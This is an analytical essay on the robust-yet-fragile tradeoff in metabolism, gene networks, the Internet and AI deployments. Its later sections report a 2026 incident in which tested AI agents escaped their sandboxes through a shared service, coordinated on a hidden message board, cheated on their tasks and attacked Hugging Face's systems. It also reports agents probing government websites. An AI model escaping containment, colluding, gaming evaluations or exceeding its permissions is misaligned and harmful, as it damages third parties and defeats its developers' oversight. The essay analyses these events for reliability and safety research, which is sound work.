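The evidence that robustness has an unavoidable drawback is firmer in biology than in forests or power grids, because in glycolysis the drawback has been proved. "Robust yet fragile" is much less informative as a general description of organisms. Every organism has survived some disturbances and can die from others, so examples of both can always be found afterwards. Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, note that life scientists often use "robustness" without a rigorous definition, which makes this problem worse.

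*Systems biology of the modified branched Entner-Doudoroff pathway in Sulfolobus solfataricus* (Figueiredo, Kouril and colleagues, 2017) models how a microbe from hot springs breaks down sugar. The researchers varied the speeds of all the reactions in the model at random and calculated how much the concentration of the end product changed. It varied by 9% at 80°C, where the microbe grows best, and by 22% at 70°C. This fits the idea that evolution makes a system robust in its usual conditions. The model also predicted that the pathway would be robust to the loss of either of its two branches. But in a real strain that lacked one branch, an intermediate product had risen about 33-fold instead of the predicted threefold.

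*Robustness and fragility in immunosenescence* (2006) makes a clearer prediction about fragility. In Stromberg and Carlson's model of the ageing immune system, memory cells adapt to past infections, so the body handles similar infections better but becomes more vulnerable to new ones. The average loss falls at first and later rises, even if no individual cell works less well with age. Researchers could test this by comparing people of the same age who have had different infections.

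Other theories of evolution predict different patterns of fragility. Krakauer and Plotkin (2002), in *Redundancy, antiredundancy, and the robustness of genomes*, report that organisms with high mutation rates and large populations can be hypersensitive to mutation. This could be useful, for instance if it quickly removes damaged individuals from the population, so hypersensitivity need not result from a trade-off with robustness to something else. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, argues that many biological parts, including some in metabolism's bow-tie network, have partly overlapping functions and can replace one another in some conditions. Such parts can help a system survive new disturbances, so an organism built this way could be less fragile to surprises than a HOT forest, whose barriers protect only against expected sparks.

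Biologists also rarely know what evolution has optimized, whereas Carlson and Doyle defined yield before building their forest model. With enough freedom to choose the goal, almost any organism can look optimal. Banga and Sager (2024), in *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology*, propose inferring the goal and its constraints from data. This avoids assuming the goal in advance, but a goal inferred from one experiment should predict the results of another.

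The glycolysis model already allows a test of this kind. At k = 3, g = 1 and h = 4, the pathway is stable, but removing ATP's inhibition of PK, which lowers g to zero, would bring it to the point of sustained oscillation. Chandra and colleagues suggest altering these feedbacks through mutations, which would let researchers test a weak point that the theory predicts.

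## Bow-tie and hourglass architectures

Many systems connect many inputs to many outputs through a small shared core, called the knot or the waist. Researchers call this shape a bow-tie when it is drawn sideways and an hourglass when it is drawn upright. Glycolysis, for example, matters so much to a cell because reactions throughout the cell run on the ATP it makes.

*Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2015) lists examples of bow-ties from nature and technology. In the human eye, about 100 million light receptors send signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Mains power from coal, oil and sunlight reaches all kinds of appliances as alternating current at a standard voltage and frequency.

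Sabrin and Dovrolis (2016), in *The Hourglass Effect in Hierarchical Dependency Networks*, define the shape exactly. They trace every chain of dependence from an input to an output and count the chains that pass through each part. If 20 chains lead into a part from the inputs and 30 lead from it to the outputs, it lies on 600 chains. The core is the smallest set of parts that covers nearly all the chains, for example 90%. A network is an hourglass if its core is smaller than it would be if every output were connected directly to its inputs. They found the shape, to varying degrees, in all six networks they analysed: two computer programs, the metabolism of two species, and the citations among US Supreme Court decisions on abortion and on pensions.

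### Metabolism

Tanaka, Csete and Doyle (2005), in *Highly optimised global organisation of metabolic networks*, describe the bow-tie in the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. The cell breaks its nutrients down into 12 precursors, such as pyruvate, which are the starting materials for everything it builds. It also charges up carriers, molecules that transfer things most reactions need, such as energy (ATP) or electrons (NADH). The precursors and carriers form the knot of the bow-tie. Long chains of simple reactions then turn the precursors into amino acids, fats and other products, using the same carriers throughout. A carrier takes part in 14 reactions on average, a precursor in between five and six, and other molecules in two or three.

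Shared precursors greatly reduce the number of pathways a cell needs. A cell that lived on 20 nutrients and made 50 products would need 1,000 separate pathways to connect every nutrient to every product. With shared precursors, it needs 20 pathways into the precursors and 50 out of them. It can also start using a new nutrient by adding one pathway instead of 50. Tanaka and colleagues argue that without the knot, a cell would need a vastly larger genome or vastly more complex enzymes, and would struggle to adapt when its surroundings changed.

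*Bow ties, metabolism and disease* (Csete and Doyle, 2004) describes a second bow-tie in how cells make proteins. Cells use a few types of copying machinery and one nearly universal genetic code to turn a large variety of genes into an even larger variety of proteins. Some of those proteins are the enzymes that run metabolism, so the two bow-ties are nested.

### The Internet Protocol

In the Internet, the waist is the Internet Protocol (IP), a set of rules for addressing packets of data and passing them on. IP packets carry email, video and web pages, and can travel over optical fibre, copper wire or radio. The inventor of a new application doesn't need to know which kind of link will carry it, and any new kind of link that can carry IP can carry every existing application. Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, calls such a waist the spanning layer and defines it as the only means of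 access to the system's resources.

A result called the Hourglass Theorem helps explain why IP does so little. According to *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022), a waist that offers stronger services can support more applications, but there are fewer ways to implement it. If IP guaranteed that every packet would arrive within a hundredth of a second, more applications could rely on it, but many radio and satellite links could not carry it. Deliberate attempts to create a suitably minimal layer have proved exceedingly difficult, according to *Interoperable Convergence of Storage, Networking, and Computation* (2017).

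IP also doesn't check who sent a packet. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019) attributes the Internet's poor security to this lack of protection in the layer that everything shares. But the theorem suggests that IP would have been harder to adopt if it had required every network to verify senders.

### Faults, hijacking and replacement

A fault in the core can reach everything that depends on it. Tanaka and colleagues point out that metabolism tolerates large changes in nutrients and products, but that relatively small fluctuations in ATP are lethal. Cells therefore regulate ATP tightly, within the limits on feedback described earlier. In the optimized forest, the largest losses occur in places with little protection. The core of a bow-tie, by contrast, may be the best-protected part of the system, in which case the main danger comes from disturbances that the protection does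 not detect.

A hijacker is one such disturbance. Anything that follows the core's rules can use the core's machinery, whether or not this benefits the rest of the system. A cell makes a virus's proteins because the virus's genes use the same code as the cell's own. Attackers on the Internet can flood a website with individually valid packets because IP delivers packets even if the recipient doesn't want them.

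Parasites and human attackers also hit the core far more often than accidents do. In one example from Friedlander and colleagues, the immune system responds to more than 1,000 microbial molecules through ten types of receptor, four adaptor proteins and two enzymes, which switch on more than 500 genes. A random fault would seldom hit one of the four adaptors. But if disabling an adaptor helps a microbe survive, natural selection can produce microbes that do it every time. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* suggests that such weak points could explain why organisms are fragile towards "specific evolved agents". A record of accidental faults would then greatly underestimate the risk to the core.

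The core is also hard to replace, because any change to it affects many other parts at once. In the 1990s, engineers could already see that the Internet would run out of addresses, so they designed IPv6 to replace IPv4, the current version of IP. Most networks still have to support IPv4, because a computer that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4.

### Trusted protocols and well-connected routers

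Some physicists argued instead that the Internet's main weakness was its best-connected routers, the machines that forward packets. They modelled the network as "scale-free", meaning the number of connections per router follows a power law, with a few highly connected hubs in the middle. Such a network survives random failures but breaks apart if an attacker removes the hubs.

Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, answered that the real hubs are at the edge of the network rather than in the middle. A router can process only a limited amount of data per second, so it can have many slow connections or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so providers combine the traffic of many users before sending it across the country. As a result, the routers with many connections are those that collect traffic from homes and offices,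 while backbone routers have a few very fast links.

Researchers compared model networks that had the same distribution of connections per router but different layouts. One had its hubs in the centre, and another was modelled on Abilene, an academic network whose backbone linked 11 US cities.

| | Hubs in the centre | Modelled on Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum traffic (billion bits per second) | 4.9 | 576 |
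| Loss of the best-connected routers | Cripples the network | Cuts off only some low-bandwidth users |
| Random rewiring that keeps each router's number of connections | Improves performance very little | Quickly ruins performance |

The designed network carried more traffic after substantial damage than the hub network did when intact. It also responded to rewiring as an optimized forest layout would respond to the rearrangement test. But Doyle and colleagues built this model to perform well, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the real Internet resembles it. To support that claim, they rely on Abilene's published map, measurement studies, and checks of commercial networks whose owners do not allow anyone to publish the details. The case is strong for Abilene but harder for outsiders to verify elsewhere.

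Doyle and colleagues argue that the Internet's real fragility lies in its protocols. The protocols work well when parts "fail off", or disappear, because the remaining routers can find another path, but much less well when parts "fail on", or keep running and do harm. Worms, spam and floods of unwanted packets exploit the mechanisms that normally make the network robust. Doyle and colleagues support this part of their argument with familiar examples and do not measure the damage, but the argument explains why adding routers would do little to stop a worm.

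### Why the shape arises

Efficiency is an obvious reason to share parts. Tanaka and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial metabolism in which molecules are words and each reaction adds or removes a letter at the end. Taking apart BAAA, BAB, BBA and BB requires eight reactions if each word has its own chain, but only six if the chains share their common steps. They built this network by hand, so the example shows that sharing is efficient, but not that blind evolution would discover it.

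Friedlander and colleagues tested whether evolution would. Their simulated networks consist of layers of nodes joined by links of varying strength, and a network's fitness depends only on how closely it converts inputs into the required outputs. Suppose a cell receives amounts a, b and c of three nutrients, and needs three products in the amounts

a + 2b + 3c, 2(a + 2b + 3c) and 5(a + 2b + 3c).

One intermediate in the amount a + 2b + 3c is enough to make all three products. This goal has rank 1, where rank is the number of independent combinations of inputs that the outputs require. If the products required three independent combinations, the rank would be 3 and every layer would need at least three nodes.

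A low-rank goal allows a narrow waist but does not require one, and most networks that meet such a goal have no waist. Whether a waist evolved depended on how mutations changed the links. When a mutation multiplied a link's strength by a random number close to 1, weak links tended to stay weak and networks lost the links they did not need. When a mutation added a random number, it could restore a weak link. Friedlander and colleagues consider multiplication more realistic for biology.

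In networks with six inputs and six outputs, the waist shrank to the rank of the goal in about 80% of runs with multiplication, but in only 3–6% with addition. Goals of full rank never produced a bow-tie. The result held when goals departed from low rank by up to about 1% and, less sharply, in a nonlinear network that recognized patterns in four pixels. Two features were enough for that task, and a layer of two nodes evolved in 75% of runs with multiplication and 45% with addition.

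Bow-ties evolved in the basic simulation without any reward for efficiency or protection against disturbances. A bow-tie in a real organism is therefore not evidence that selection favoured robustness, even if the shape provides some. The model also predicts that core components should be among the oldest, because the original core nodes usually stayed in place when a network grew towards a goal of the same rank. Biologists could check this against the evolutionary ages of genes.

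*The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture* (Akhshabi and Dovrolis, 2011) explains the Internet's waist by competition instead. In its model, EvoArch, a protocol gains value from the higher-layer protocols that use it, and may die out if a more valuable protocol in its own layer does much the same job. Georgia Tech's *How the Internet Got Its Hourglass Shape* (2011) reports that protocols near the top are so specialized that they rarely compete, which allows many to survive. In the middle, protocols overlap more, and a few displace the rest. Protocols below the waist all serve those few, so they have similar values and many can coexist.

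Dovrolis told Georgia Tech that the core protocols that survive are often lower-quality ones that appeared early and had the right connections. In Cablefax's *How the Internet's Architecture Got Its Hourglass Shape*, he recommends that designers of a future Internet put more protocols in the middle layers, so that no single one becomes impossible to replace. This would probably sacrifice some of the simplicity of a single waist, since applications would have to support several protocols or rely on translation between them.

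The explanation assumes that protocols become steadily more specialized towards the top. Friedlander and colleagues accept this for technology but not for biology in general. It may still apply to embryos. According to *Emergence and Evolution of Hierarchical Structure in Complex Systems* (2018), Akhshabi and co-authors later found that gene networks become more specific as development proceeds. *Architectural innovation* (2012) criticizes EvoArch for including users' incentives only indirectly, through the value that protocols gain from one another. This is a serious limitation for questions such as why IPv6 has been adopted slowly, because adoption depends on what network owners gain by switching.

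### Gene networks with a wide core

In *Bow-tie architecture of gene regulatory networks in species of varying complexity*, Ghosh Roy, He and colleagues (2021) compared the networks through which genes control one another in six species. They defined the core as the largest set of genes in which each can influence every other, directly or through intermediates, a definition that does not require the core to be narrow.

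| Species | Genes in the input layer | Genes in the core | Genes in the output layer | Share of regulators in the core | Core compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 8 | 54 | 2,257 | 25% | Smaller |
| Yeast | 11 | 83 | 5,003 | 52% | Smaller |
| *Arabidopsis* (a plant) | 43 | 422 | 15,943 | 74% | Larger |
| Fruit fly | 1 | 86 | 12,236 | 58% | Larger |
| Mouse | 3 | 1,203 | 17,670 | 91% | Larger |
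| Human | 3 | 1,187 | 20,901 | 82% | Larger |

In species with more cell types, the core tends to contain a larger share of the regulators, the genes that control others. Ghosh Roy and colleagues suggest that a larger core makes an organism more robust to scattered disturbances but more fragile to disturbances aimed at the core. They present this as a hypothesis because they analysed the networks' structure, not their response to damage.

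In every species, the core contains more genes than the input layer, so none of these networks narrows to a waist as metabolism does. They therefore neither support nor contradict the explanations that Friedlander and colleagues and Akhshabi and Dovrolis offer for narrow cores. The trend across species may partly reflect differences in how strictly the databases select links. Adding random links enlarged the core, but the trend roughly held when the researchers added or removed 10% of the links.

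### Shared cores and the sizes of losses

A bow-tie helps predict where a system is fragile, but it doesn't imply any particular distribution of losses. Suppose 1,000 services depend on one protocol, and each also has one component of its own. A failure then takes down either one service or all 1,000. Now add 100 components that each support ten services and ten that each support 100. If all the components are equally likely to fail, about a tenth of failures take down ten or more services and about a hundredth take down 100 or more, which is roughly a power law with α = 1. The two systems have the same waist, but their losses differ because of the components around it. The distribution would also change if the protocol failed more or less often than the other components.

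Tanaka and colleagues report an approximate power law in metabolism, but it describes how many reactions each molecule takes part in, not the size of any loss. They attribute it to the mix of a few carriers used in many reactions and many other molecules used in only a few each. The number of connections can also be a misleading guide to weak points. Removing the carriers from a diagram of part of *H. pylori*'s metabolism leaves the pathways connected, whereas removing precursors, which have far fewer connections, breaks them, and losing those precursors would kill the cell.

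Tanaka and colleagues and Doyle and colleagues both call their systems HOT, but they use the term more loosely than Carlson and Doyle did for the forest. They let the "O" stand for "organized" as well as "optimized" and the "T" for "tradeoffs" as well as "tolerance", and Doyle and colleagues add that their results do not require a formally optimal design. A bow-tie can be HOT in this broader sense without the fixed budget and spark distribution that produced α = 1/d. An investigator assessing the risk in such a system would learn more by finding out what depends on the core and who can use it than by fitting a line to past failures.

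## Would optimized AI deployments show the same pattern?

AI deployments also build many uses around a shared core, usually a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Developers train the model further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Agent software lets the model carry out long, multi-step tasks using tools such as search engines and databases. All of this runs in data centres, often on computers rented from a cloud company.

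HOT maps onto this stack fairly easily.

| Forest | AI deployment |
|---|---|
| Spark | A fault or request that could cause harm, such as a slow tool, an outdated database, a malicious prompt or an impossible task |
| Spark distribution | How often each kind of trouble occurs |
| Firebreaks | Tests, monitoring, filters and barriers between components |
| Land lost to firebreaks | Staff time, computing power and slower answers |
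| Trees burned | Downtime, wrong answers and damage to outsiders |

Almost any engineered system could fill the right-hand column, so the mapping alone is not evidence that HOT applies. The PLR model has a heavy tail only if designers divide protection according to how often each disturbance occurs and care only about the average loss, and if losses grow at a regular rate as protection decreases. The forest model also requires failures to spread until a barrier stops them.

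### Training on human feedback

Maxim Raginsky, an electrical engineer, applied HOT to AI in *The Paradox of Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2025). He claims that developers endlessly train AI systems on human feedback "to force them to operate in a HOT state". In this kind of training, people compare a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like those they preferred.

Raginsky's argument is about the layers of complex systems, not the statistics of losses. Each layer hides the details of the layers below it, which makes the system easier to use but also easier to hijack. Software that gives users the convenient illusion of talking to a person can also let an attacker create a harmful illusion. Raginsky sees the same weakness in cells, markets and language. In language, for example, readers who concentrate on the meaning of a sentence often miss a repeated word.

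Training on human feedback resembles the forester's task in one respect, because it raises an average score over a sample of requests. A model may therefore do well on requests like those in the sample and badly on others. But Raginsky offers no measurements, and he doesn't identify a limited amount of protection that the training allocates. Attackers can also hijack systems that nobody has optimized. He makes a plausible case for hypersensitivity in AI systems but gives no reason to expect a power law in their losses.

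Research on image recognition provides more specific evidence of hypersensitivity. Weiyu Xu, Ziqing Lu and colleagues analyzed mathematically why tiny changes to a picture can fool a neural network (University of Iowa, 2026). In their example, noise makes a network classify a panda as a bubble, although people still see a panda. They attribute this to feature compression, meaning that a trained network effectively uses only a small subset of the meaningful features.

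A simplified example shows why compression matters. Suppose a picture has 10,000 features, each equal to +1 for a panda and −1 for a bubble. To fool a classifier that adds up all the features, an attacker must move the picture a distance of 100, the square root of 10,000. If the classifier adds up only 100 of the features, a distance of 10 is enough. Both classifiers may be equally accurate on ordinary pictures.

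Compression looks like the specialization that makes HOT systems fragile, but a network's fragility may be avoidable. Xu's team found that a trained network can be far less robust than the theoretically best classifier. If a classifier can be both accurate and more robust, the network doesn't have to be fragile to be accurate. Its fragility is closer to what Alderson and Doyle call gratuitous fragility. The Xu analysis covers neural networks in general, not the effect of human feedback.

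### Where operators put their protection

Operators do direct some protection at the most frequent faults. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 serious incidents that occurred from April to June 2025 at a Microsoft service that runs AI models. The software that runs the models caused about 60% of the incidents, and about 40% of those were timeouts. Engineers had already begun to keep connections alive during long requests, and for one customer the share of requests that timed out fell from 2.72% to 0.47% in a month.

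Monitoring was weaker where traffic was light, as HOT would predict. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend more sensitive alarms for rarely used endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to). But they attribute only about one of the 156 incidents mainly to low traffic, so the evidence for HOT here is weak.

Other evidence suggests that operators protect against faults that are easy to measure, whether or not those are the most common. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) analysed 150 incidents in systems that combine AI models with databases, tools and other components. In 51% of them, the system kept producing wrong output while every health check passed. Operators took an average of 4.2 days to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a scheduled job changed how a database represented its documents, so searches returned irrelevant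 ones. The model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained.

An operator who allocated monitoring by how often each type of failure occurs would not leave half of all incidents so poorly covered. The 51% may not hold for AI systems in general, because 97 of the incidents came from open-source projects and the rest from a few organizations. The roughly 500-fold difference in detection time is harder to explain by the choice of incidents.

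Even an operator who allocates effort by frequency may not follow the rule that HOT requires. A team that tests a random sample of real requests spends effort on each kind in proportion to its frequency, whereas the best allocation in the one-dimensional PLR model is proportional to the square root of frequency. The difference is large in the earlier example with three classes of disturbance.

| Division of protection | Average loss | Loss from the rare class |
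|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 3 |
| Proportional to the square root of frequency (HOT) | 1.82 | 13.49 |
| Proportional to frequency | 3 | 100 |

Testing in proportion to traffic does no better on average than protecting everything equally, and its worst loss is more than seven times that of the HOT design. An AI deployment tested this way could have a very heavy tail of losses, but the cause would be poor optimization.

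### How losses depend on protection

Paul and Nandy also measured the effect of protection directly. They built a test system with six components, including a search tool, a language model and software that coordinates the others. They injected 23 kinds of fault, running each 100 times with and without each protective measure.

Circuit breakers, which cut off a component after repeated errors, reduced the average number of components a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Giving each component its own memory and other resources cut the share of simultaneous requests affected from 78% to 28%. This separation raised peak memory use by 18%, and checks on output quality added about 120 milliseconds to each request. Protection therefore limits losses but uses memory and time, consistent with HOT's requirement that protection consume resources.

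Predicting a power law also requires knowing how quickly losses fall as protection increases. Paul and Nandy compared each measure only with its absence, and the estimated rate depends on what counts as protection. If protection means memory, an 18% increase made the loss 2.8 times smaller, which in the PLR model implies about six dimensions and an α of about 0.16. If it means the number of separate resource pools, which rose from one to six, the same reduction in loss implies 0.57 dimensions and an α of about 1.7.

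Geometry determines the dimension in a forest, but software has no equivalent. AI losses such as downtime, wrong answers and stolen data don't even share a unit. It is therefore even more tempting to choose the dimension after seeing the data for AI than for websites and power grids, where this is already a problem.

### Average performance as the goal

Common measures of reliability are indifferent to risk in the same way as the HOT forester. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, explain that OpenAI scores its daily downtime as

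minutes of major outage + 0.3 × minutes of partial outage.

This formula counts ten one-hour outages the same as one ten-hour outage. So does the measure Microsoft's service uses, the share of valid requests that succeed. An operator who optimizes either measure has no special reason to prevent the longest outage. A customer may care a great deal about the difference, because stored answers can cover a short interruption but not a long one.

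Developers do not apply this indifference everywhere. Paul and Nandy recommend that systems that need fast answers hold output for checking only when the stakes are high, and otherwise just log problems. This allocates protection by possible damage as well as frequency, as a risk-averse COLD design would. One company can therefore be risk-neutral about downtime and risk-averse about dangerous output, so no single objective describes the whole stack.

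### How far failures spread

Ranganathan and colleagues report that 150 of the 156 serious incidents at Microsoft's service affected only one endpoint, and that engineers took no action beyond monitoring in almost half of them. This is good evidence that the barriers usually worked, though it covers only one company over three months.

Chu and colleagues studied outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024 and found that some providers contained them much less than others. About 58% of OpenAI's incidents affected only one of its four services, whereas 72% of Anthropic's affected all three of its own.

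They observed no correlation between outages at different providers, but their counts are also consistent with a weak one. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had one. Since ChatGPT had outages on about 11% of days, about 3 shared days would be expected by chance. Both providers had more incidents on weekdays, which would raise the expected number to between 4 and 5 at most. The remaining excess could easily be due to chance.

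Several providers can fail together, as on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages (OECD, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, 2026). They may have shared a supplier that failed, or users may have left one failing service and overloaded the others, much as power shifts to neighbouring lines when one trips. The timing alone can't rule out coincidence. As Notebookcheck (2026) notes, a second subscription helps customers only if it runs on different infrastructure.

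Disruption also appears to be growing. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports figures from Ookla, which counts user complaints on the website Downdetector. Across four AI applications, the number of days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of complaints rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. If the median covers the whole period, growth in the number of users would explain part of this increase even if reliability had not changed.

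Inside an AI system, one error can affect many components. In 8 of the 10 timeout incidents that Paul and Nandy examined, a single slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60–80% within minutes. They also cite experiments by Xie and colleagues (2026), in which a single false statement planted among cooperating agents led to widespread failure. Adding a layer that traced where each claim came from raised the defence's success rate from 0.32 to 0.89. However, Paul and Nandy found amplification from one component to others in only 34% of their incidents, and their six-component test system is too small to show whether cascades have a heavy tail.

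Several systems can also go wrong together without any failure spreading between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because accurate models that agreed on the right answer would be counted as sharing an error.

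Using one model to check another is a common safeguard, but correlated errors weaken it. Out of 1,000 questions that both models get wrong, the checker would accept about 600 of the first model's answers, compared with 333 if their errors were uncorrelated. The backup computer on Ariane 5 similarly had the same fault as the main one.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to choose applicants for interview. If 20 employers each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Many separate mistakes fell on the same people and added up to a large loss for them, although no employer's decision affected another's.

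### What outage records show about the tail

Incident duration is the best public evidence about the size of AI losses. In the records of Chu and colleagues, incidents took a median of about one hour and an average of about three hours to resolve. More than 90% ended within ten hours, but 6–8% lasted over a day. Under an exponential distribution with an average of three hours, only about 1 in 3,000 would last that long.

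The durations therefore vary widely, but they don't look like a power law. Anthropic's incidents lasted 2.70 hours on average. Given the other percentages Chu and colleagues report, that average is possible only if the incidents longer than a day averaged no more than about 26 hours. Under a power law with α = 1, half of those incidents would have lasted more than 48 hours. The average and the percentages may cover different incidents, but either way the figures don't show a long tail beyond one day.

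Duration is also a poor measure of total loss. An hour-long outage during the working day affects far more people than one at night, and a wrong answer can do serious damage without any outage.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

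OpenAI wrongly assumed that its agents were isolated. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer with restricted access to the outside world, and intended the agents to work separately. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, which agents used to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. The shared service was therefore a core that connected sandboxes across the barriers, which is a much larger flaw than one stray tree in a firebreak.

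The test's designers had also not planned for the trigger. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that couldn't solve them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

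Protection was thinner in these tests than in OpenAI's public products. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) states that OpenAI's production safeguards would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. HOT predicts large losses where protection is thin. But OpenAI had weakened the safeguards partly so that the tests would reveal what its models could do, so the thin protection is weak evidence that OpenAI had divided a limited budget according to risk.

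The incident differs from the HOT forest in a more basic way. The agents searched for weaknesses and told one another what they found, whereas sparks land regardless of where the firebreaks have gaps. A barrier that almost always stops random faults may fail quickly against hundreds of agents that keep testing it. Historical fault rates would then greatly underestimate the risk, as they do for a core under attack.

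Optimization may also have made the sparks more frequent. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training rewarded some of the cheating, which may have reinforced it. In HOT, by contrast, the spark distribution is fixed before the designer starts work. CyberScoop's article *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the breach as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment is the effort to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. In the forest model, improving both would reduce the number of sparks through alignment and strengthen the firebreaks through security.

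Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings from earlier, smaller failures. One team had noticed activity on a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Their repairs happened to erase the board, but testing resumed and agents had built a new one by 8 July. Small failures therefore reveal a weakness only if the information reaches someone who can act on it.

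Both accounts have limits. METR's investigation concentrated on 7–13 July and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information. More importantly, we can infer almost nothing about the distribution of losses from one incident.

### Autonomy and retreat

In the SOC explanation, by contrast, developers keep giving AI systems more autonomy until an incident forces them to reduce it. This would be Bouchaud's cycle of trimmed margins and breakdowns, where the margins are human approvals, restrictions on tools and time for testing.

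After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, restricted internet access and added monitoring, which fits the second half of the cycle. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the company had again paused training of its latest models, after agents probed US government websites. If developers relax these restrictions after a few quiet months and another incident follows, the pattern will more closely resemble a sandpile's.

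Two pauses in two months are not enough to establish a cycle. A self-organizing system also needs feedback that returns it to roughly the same critical point, whereas AI capabilities keep growing. Permissions that were safe for last year's model may be dangerous for this year's, so the safety margin can shrink even if nobody deliberately reduces it. Foresight can also interrupt the cycle. OpenAI cites the abilities of its next model, Astra, as a separate reason for its stronger safeguards, as a grid engineer might strengthen a line based on a forecast.

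The July incident's growth doesn't suggest a system at its critical point either. More than 50 agents found the message board within a few hours of the first message, and hundreds followed as OpenAI launched more. Activity fell sharply only after many runs ended. At first, each participant must have drawn in more than one other on average, which puts R₀ above 1. This fits a pile pushed well past its critical slope better than one that stays there. In that case, a line fitted to small incidents would underestimate the large ones.

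Outage records don't settle the question. Chu and colleagues found that incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were most common during working hours, and that OpenAI's weekly incident counts were correlated with its counts up to 12 weeks earlier. A self-organizing system under heavy load could produce these results, but so could steady growth in the number of users.

### Fast repairs and cautious designers

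Software is easier to repair than forests or power lines because developers can change it quickly and copy a fix to every machine. This should keep a HOT system close to its optimum and leave little time for a hidden weakness to do damage.

However, repairs to AI systems are not always fast. In the Microsoft data, a quarter of serious incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control in April 2025, and more than about 49 hours in May. Silent failures take days to notice, which delays their repair. The message board also reappeared shortly after OpenAI's repairs, because fixing one route doesn't remove the underlying behaviour. Fast patching should therefore shorten familiar failures more than unfamiliar ones.

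Designers can also choose to be risk-averse. The COLD forester gave up little by doing so, and the measures that Paul and Nandy tested used fairly little extra memory and time. Risk aversion is harder to apply to AI because COLD requires knowing the largest possible loss. The forester can lose at most the whole forest, but an agent that reaches the internet can damage systems its developer doesn't know about.

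The developer may also bear only part of the loss. OpenAI stood to benefit from the results of the July tests, but Hugging Face suffered much of the damage. Like the separate owners of a divided forest, a developer could be very cautious about its own losses and still expose other people to too much risk.

### Incident data that would decide

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should find out which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether copies of a model colluded, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR also thinks they should check whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause.

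Testing HOT would also require recording how often each kind of trouble occurred and how much protection the developer had assigned to it beforehand. HOT predicts that rarer kinds receive less protection and cause larger losses. Existing classifications cover too narrow a range of frequencies to show this. The 15 kinds of failure that Paul and Nandy name vary only about threefold in frequency, so the one-dimensional PLR model predicts less than a twofold difference in loss. A useful test would include events thousands of times rarer than ordinary timeouts.

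Testing SOC requires a history of the safety margin, including how many actions agents may take without approval, which systems they can reach, and how those limits changed after each incident. If SOC is right, the limits should loosen during quiet periods and tighten after failures, and incidents should become larger as the margin shrinks. The history should also include near misses, because they show whether developers respond to warnings or only to damage.

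Experiments could answer some questions sooner. Researchers could give a test system a fixed budget for monitoring and isolation, optimize it for one mixture of faults, and then change the mixture. They could also run the rearrangement test by moving the same barriers to random places. The experiment should include both random faults and agents that search for gaps, since the July incident suggests that the two stress a barrier in very different ways.

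Companies may already have enough data for a first estimate of α. If Microsoft had measured the loss from each of its 156 incidents, and all of them lay in the tail, the standard error would be only about 8% of the estimate. But confidentiality agreements limited Ranganathan and colleagues to publishing anonymized totals.
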